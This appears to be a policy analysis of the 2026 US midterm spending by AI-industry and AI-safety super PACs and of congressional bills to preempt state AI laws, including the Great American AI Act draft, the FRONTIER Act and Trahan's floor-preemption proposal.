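The table lists the main races in which the AI groups' spending is known. All were general elections except the New York primary, though some of the money went to candidates in earlier primaries.

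| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner | Who got the result it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Micah Lasher | Leading the Future |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) | Neither network |
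| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Neither network |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) | Neither network |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) | Neither network |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts | Public First |
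| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint's Democratic opponent | Guardrails Alliance |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); its ally You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel | Public First |
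| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) | Neither network |

Trackers count Leading the Future's spending in South Carolina differently. Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings, White counted nearly $4.1 million, and Stan reported $4.8 million. By any of these counts, it was the group's largest expenditure in a competitive general election. Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" over her association with the industry.

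Scott Wiener, whom Public First supported, also won. He will represent California's 11th district, the San Francisco seat held by Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Of the legislators who wrote the two best-known state bills on frontier AI, only Wiener, whose bill was the stricter one, won his race.

### Testing the claim that safety groups won

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry groups had failed while pro-safety groups "won big". He expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and strong AI legislation to become much more likely.

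The first half of that judgment holds for Leading the Future's competitive races. Hashim thought South Carolina was the only competitive race the network had entered, but Gage counts three, adding Montana and North Carolina. Leading the Future lost all three. The network did much better in safe seats, where its money probably made no difference.

The claim about safety groups is true mainly of those that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans. Gage and White report results for 17 candidates on the November ballot whom Leading the Future, Alliance for a Better Future or Public First had supported. All five Democrats won, and all twelve Republicans lost except Ricketts in Nebraska. A candidate's party therefore predicted 16 of the 17 results, and was a much better predictor than which side of the AI debate had paid for the advertisements.

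The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported Scott Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won. Republicans backed by Public First also lost in two Texas districts, but Democrats it backed won in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

The same pattern appears in spending unrelated to AI. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that WinSenate, the main Democratic super PAC for Senate races, spent $281.5 million in decided contests, all of it backing winners. Its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC, spent $345.1 million, only 3% of it backing winners. The national swing explains such a gap far better than the quality of either group's advertisements.

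All ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. The total is eleven defeats if Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost to Brown, is counted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, and Gage warns that the effects of the spending and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat cannot be explained by a swing to his own party.

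Many of the advertisements also took no position on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. In Texas, another advertisement praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". An exception was an Alliance for a Better Future advertisement in Kansas, which promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The Republican it supported lost, but the group had spent only $81,000.

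Hashim thought AI had decided only some local races and ballot measures, not the election as a whole. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, but those votes were about buildings, power and water near people's homes. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can call something a major factor and still vote for the party they would have chosen without it.

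Hashim's prediction about fear could still be right even if the money changed few results, because members deciding whether to support an AI bill need only remember that the industry's candidates lost. El-Sayed said during his primary that he was not afraid of AI companies retaliating against him, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. He won the Senate seat despite the million dollars spent on his opponent.

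Leading the Future remains a threat, however. It has money left and told reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares" about the issue. In a year without a large swing, a few million dollars might decide a close race. The network also supported many members in safe seats, who may listen to its lobbyists even if they didn't need its help to win.

### What polls show about state AI rules

Public opinion gives legislators another reason to resist preemption. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies found that voters opposed it by about three to one. A Gallup survey later that year found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development, though Gallup's question did not cover whether states or Congress should write them.

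The president's executive order did not reflect this mood. An essay on Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, said the order challenged "the will of voters across blue and red states". Both Republican and Democratic legislatures had been passing AI laws, which supports this description, but few people vote for a state legislator because of an AI bill.

The 2026 exit poll shows that concern about AI had grown by the midterms. It does not show what voters thought of preemption, since someone worried about AI might want a strict national law as much as a strict state one. Opposition to the moratorium does not show which of these voters prefer either, because the moratorium came with no federal safety rules. As with SB 1047, poll results on preemption would probably depend on how pollsters worded the question.

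## Bills in Congress that would preempt state laws

When the moratorium failed in July 2025, supporters of preemption still had no way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold and no federal rules to replace the state ones. They first looked for another bill to which they could attach a ban on state AI laws. By June 2026, members of both parties were writing bills that would both limit state laws and impose federal duties on developers.

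Two examples of state rules help to compare these proposals. One is California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The other is a hypothetical but typical child-safety rule that requires companion chatbots to check users' ages and block conversations that encourage self-harm.

### The defence bill and the White House framework

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and few members want to vote against it, so members often attach measures that could not pass alone. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the bill, so supporters would not have had to present preemption as a budget item. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to accept preemption.

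House Republican leaders considered preempting state AI laws in November 2025. Trahan (2026) says in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the White House tried to insert "that same ban", meaning the ten-year moratorium, into legislation. If her description is right, the proposal offered Democrats nothing in return for their votes. The attempt failed, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December.

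The order directed two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill. In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported. Such a standard would probably have replaced SB 53 with lighter requirements. The chatbot rule seemed less likely to be preempted, because the order had directed the advisers to exempt child-safety laws.

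### The June draft

At the start of June, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the next day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, including Scott Peters of California, who had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier.

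The draft would impose federal duties on developers and, in exchange, stop states from regulating how companies develop models. Most of the duties came from state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, as in California. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The auditor would check whether the company kept its promises, as Illinois requires, and whether those promises were good enough, which no state law requires. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

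In return, the draft would have preempted for three years any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, enforced laws that apply to everyone, and let injured people sue under common law.

Trahan's office said the draft would preempt the California law on training-data summaries that xAI had challenged in court, Roll Call reported. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. SB 53 would therefore have been unenforceable for three years. The draft would not have preempted the chatbot rule, which governs use, unless a state had written it to control how developers train their models.

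DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the main federal duties, in the transparency and audit sections, would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not renewed the provisions, states would have regained their powers just as most of the federal rules ended. The bill was a better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium, which was longer and came with no federal duties.

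### Who opposed the draft

Industry, civil society and labour groups still opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described a revolt that included unions and consumer advocates, and reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

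Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the draft takes the existing floor of state law "and turns it into a federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

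On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. State lawmakers of both parties had also opposed the moratorium, but this time they objected even though the bill included federal safety rules.

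Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between House Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Members had a reason to wait on a deal because a Democratic panel was already preparing AI policies in case the party won the House.

The White House had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so it might find the federal duties in Obernolte and Trahan's draft too heavy. The two also faced Democrats who thought the draft's limits on states went too far.

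The Institute for Law & AI took a position between these two, calling the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposing its passage as written. It said a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Trahan told reporters on 9 June that the draft was open to change and that she hoped for action within the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

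### The FRONTIER Act's duties

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept only the parts of the draft about frontier developers. News of the Hugging Face attack had broken days earlier, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, appeared to cite it in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

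The bill sorts companies partly by what they spend. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A start-up that trained such a model, earned $200 million and spent $2 billion in that time would be exempt from most of SB 53, whose financial threshold depends on revenue alone, but would have to meet the federal bill's requirements for large developers.

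| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None | Licensed auditors judge whether developers keep their promises and whether those promises are adequate | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; licensed assessors also judge very large developers' safeguards |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | None | None | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
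| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Maximum ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws displaced | California's city and county rules only | Laws on model development, for three years | New duties in three areas, with no end date |

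A developer that withheld its safety framework for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million under the federal bill. California's maximum would be $1 million if the state counted the whole period as one violation.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The power resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, but SB 1047 would have required developers themselves to hold back a dangerous model, whereas this power would restrict one only after an official acts.

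The licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, but the section on assessors does not expressly require it to follow their recommendations.

### What section 9(b) would take from the states

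Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

Under a set of savings clauses, states keep laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, laws that protect minors, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. They may also regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

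Section 9 does not define "new". It could mean duties that a state enacts after the federal bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive intact. It could also mean duties beyond those in the federal bill, in which case California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that match federal law. The sponsors clearly intended to displace at least part of SB 53, since Trahan's office wrote that the clause "is aimed at" that law, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court would begin with the statute's words, so a company that relied on the sponsors' summary might lose.

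Even on the sponsors' reading, SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because they fall outside the three areas, unlike its safety frameworks and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that an employee could use the bill's confidential channel to report a danger and then lose their job for it. State law would still protect safety staff in California.

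The chatbot rule would be better protected from preemption than under the June draft. States may generally regulate the use of AI only if their laws impose no duties on how developers train, test or release models. The clause on minors has no such condition, so a state could apparently require a developer to train its chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm.

Section 9(b) also leaves states more room than its sponsors suggest when they talk of a national standard. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing dangerous models and shutdown requirement all fall outside the three areas, so on a plain reading a state could enact them. The June draft would have blocked all three requirements until it expired. Developers could still argue that a state ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, but they would have to persuade a court. The bill would standardise duties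 that the largest companies already accept in several states, but not the ones the industry fought hardest in 2024.

### Who backed the narrower bill

The changes won over several critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Both remarks come from *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that collected praise for the bill, though several contributors added that it still needed work.

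The Alliance for a Better Future also endorsed the bill, calling it a "targeted, risk-based approach". The group later spent on the industry's side in several Senate races, so its support suggests that at least some of the industry's political allies found strict federal duties for a handful of companies acceptable.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

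The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on audits of AI companies, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Section 9 would take effect immediately, before several of the federal duties began. The government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Very large developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the first assessor able to take on a client was licensed. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, SB 53's incident reports could end months before federal ones began.

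The new federal office might also be weak. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for an existing federal AI centre and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. The July bill gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill has no section establishing the office and includes none of the June draft's funding or hiring power. States would give up working laws for rules that the federal government might not have the staff to enforce.

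State attorneys general, many of whom had opposed the moratorium, would provide some protection against that. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general who opts in could receive incident and audit reports and sue a developer for the federal penalties. But the US Attorney General could take over, because a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's. An administration that wanted a lenient settlement could use this power to sideline a stricter state.

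### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan called in a new summary for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal bill. In July she had promised developers "a single, clear national standard". She now describes the July bill's safety requirements as "the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress".

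She also wants stricter federal duties. Independent evaluators would have access inside the largest companies, and developers would have to report near misses. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. The power to order corrections would fill the gap in the July bill's rules on assessors.

The table shows what each proposal would do to the two test rules. The first row assumes that the defence-bill text matched the House moratorium, as Trahan describes it.

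| Proposal | SB 53 | Child-safety rule for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Defence-bill attempt, late 2025 | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Probably replaced by a lighter standard | Probably survives |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Unenforceable for three years | Survives if it regulates use |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Loses its safety frameworks and incident reports, on the sponsors' reading | Survives |
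| Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Survives wherever it is stricter than federal law | Survives |

A federal minimum standard, or floor, would deny preemption's supporters most of what they want, because it would displace only weaker state laws. The strictest state would still set the rule for the whole country. If New York shortened its deadline for incident reports to 24 hours, a developer would have to meet it even if federal law allowed 72.

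Developers would still benefit from a federal minimum. It would bind rivals in states that have no frontier AI law, and legislators who trusted it might see less need for laws of their own. But those benefits depend on what states choose to do, because a minimum, unlike a ceiling, would not stop them from passing stricter laws.

A floor would also create a new kind of dispute over which law is "more protective". SB 53 gives developers more time to report incidents than the July bill does, but it would cover a developer that earned $600 million last year and spent too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill. If courts compared whole laws, California might keep or lose all of SB 53, but if they compared one provision at a time, it would keep the wider coverage and lose the longer reporting deadline.

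### The Congress that meets in January

By early December 2026 no preemption bill had become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Like every unfinished bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

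Trahan's bill will compete with many others. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own framework instead of Trahan's deal with Republicans. She may have switched to a federal floor, which state laws could exceed, partly to keep her bill acceptable to Democrats who now have less need to compromise.

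Democratic control makes another moratorium very unlikely, because the party's leaders will decide which bills get a vote. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* reported on 4 December 2026 that the party considers action necessary because AI is developing quickly.

Passing a law will be harder than blocking one. With 54 senators or slightly more, Democrats would need several Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

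Trump has little reason to sign a bill that only sets a floor, because it would preserve much of the patchwork of state laws he objects to and add federal duties the White House has resisted. He might accept something closer to the July bill, with strong federal duties and a uniform rule in a few areas. Democrats would then have to decide whether to give up parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in exchange for the power to halt a dangerous model, which no state has.

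They could also attach federal rules to next year's defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. A veto would then put the whole bill at risk, though Trump vetoed a defence bill in 2020 and Congress overrode him. Without a deal, the state laws stay in force and legislatures can keep adding to them. Trahan writes that lawmakers in Massachusetts and elsewhere are now asking "how far they can go, not whether to go at all".
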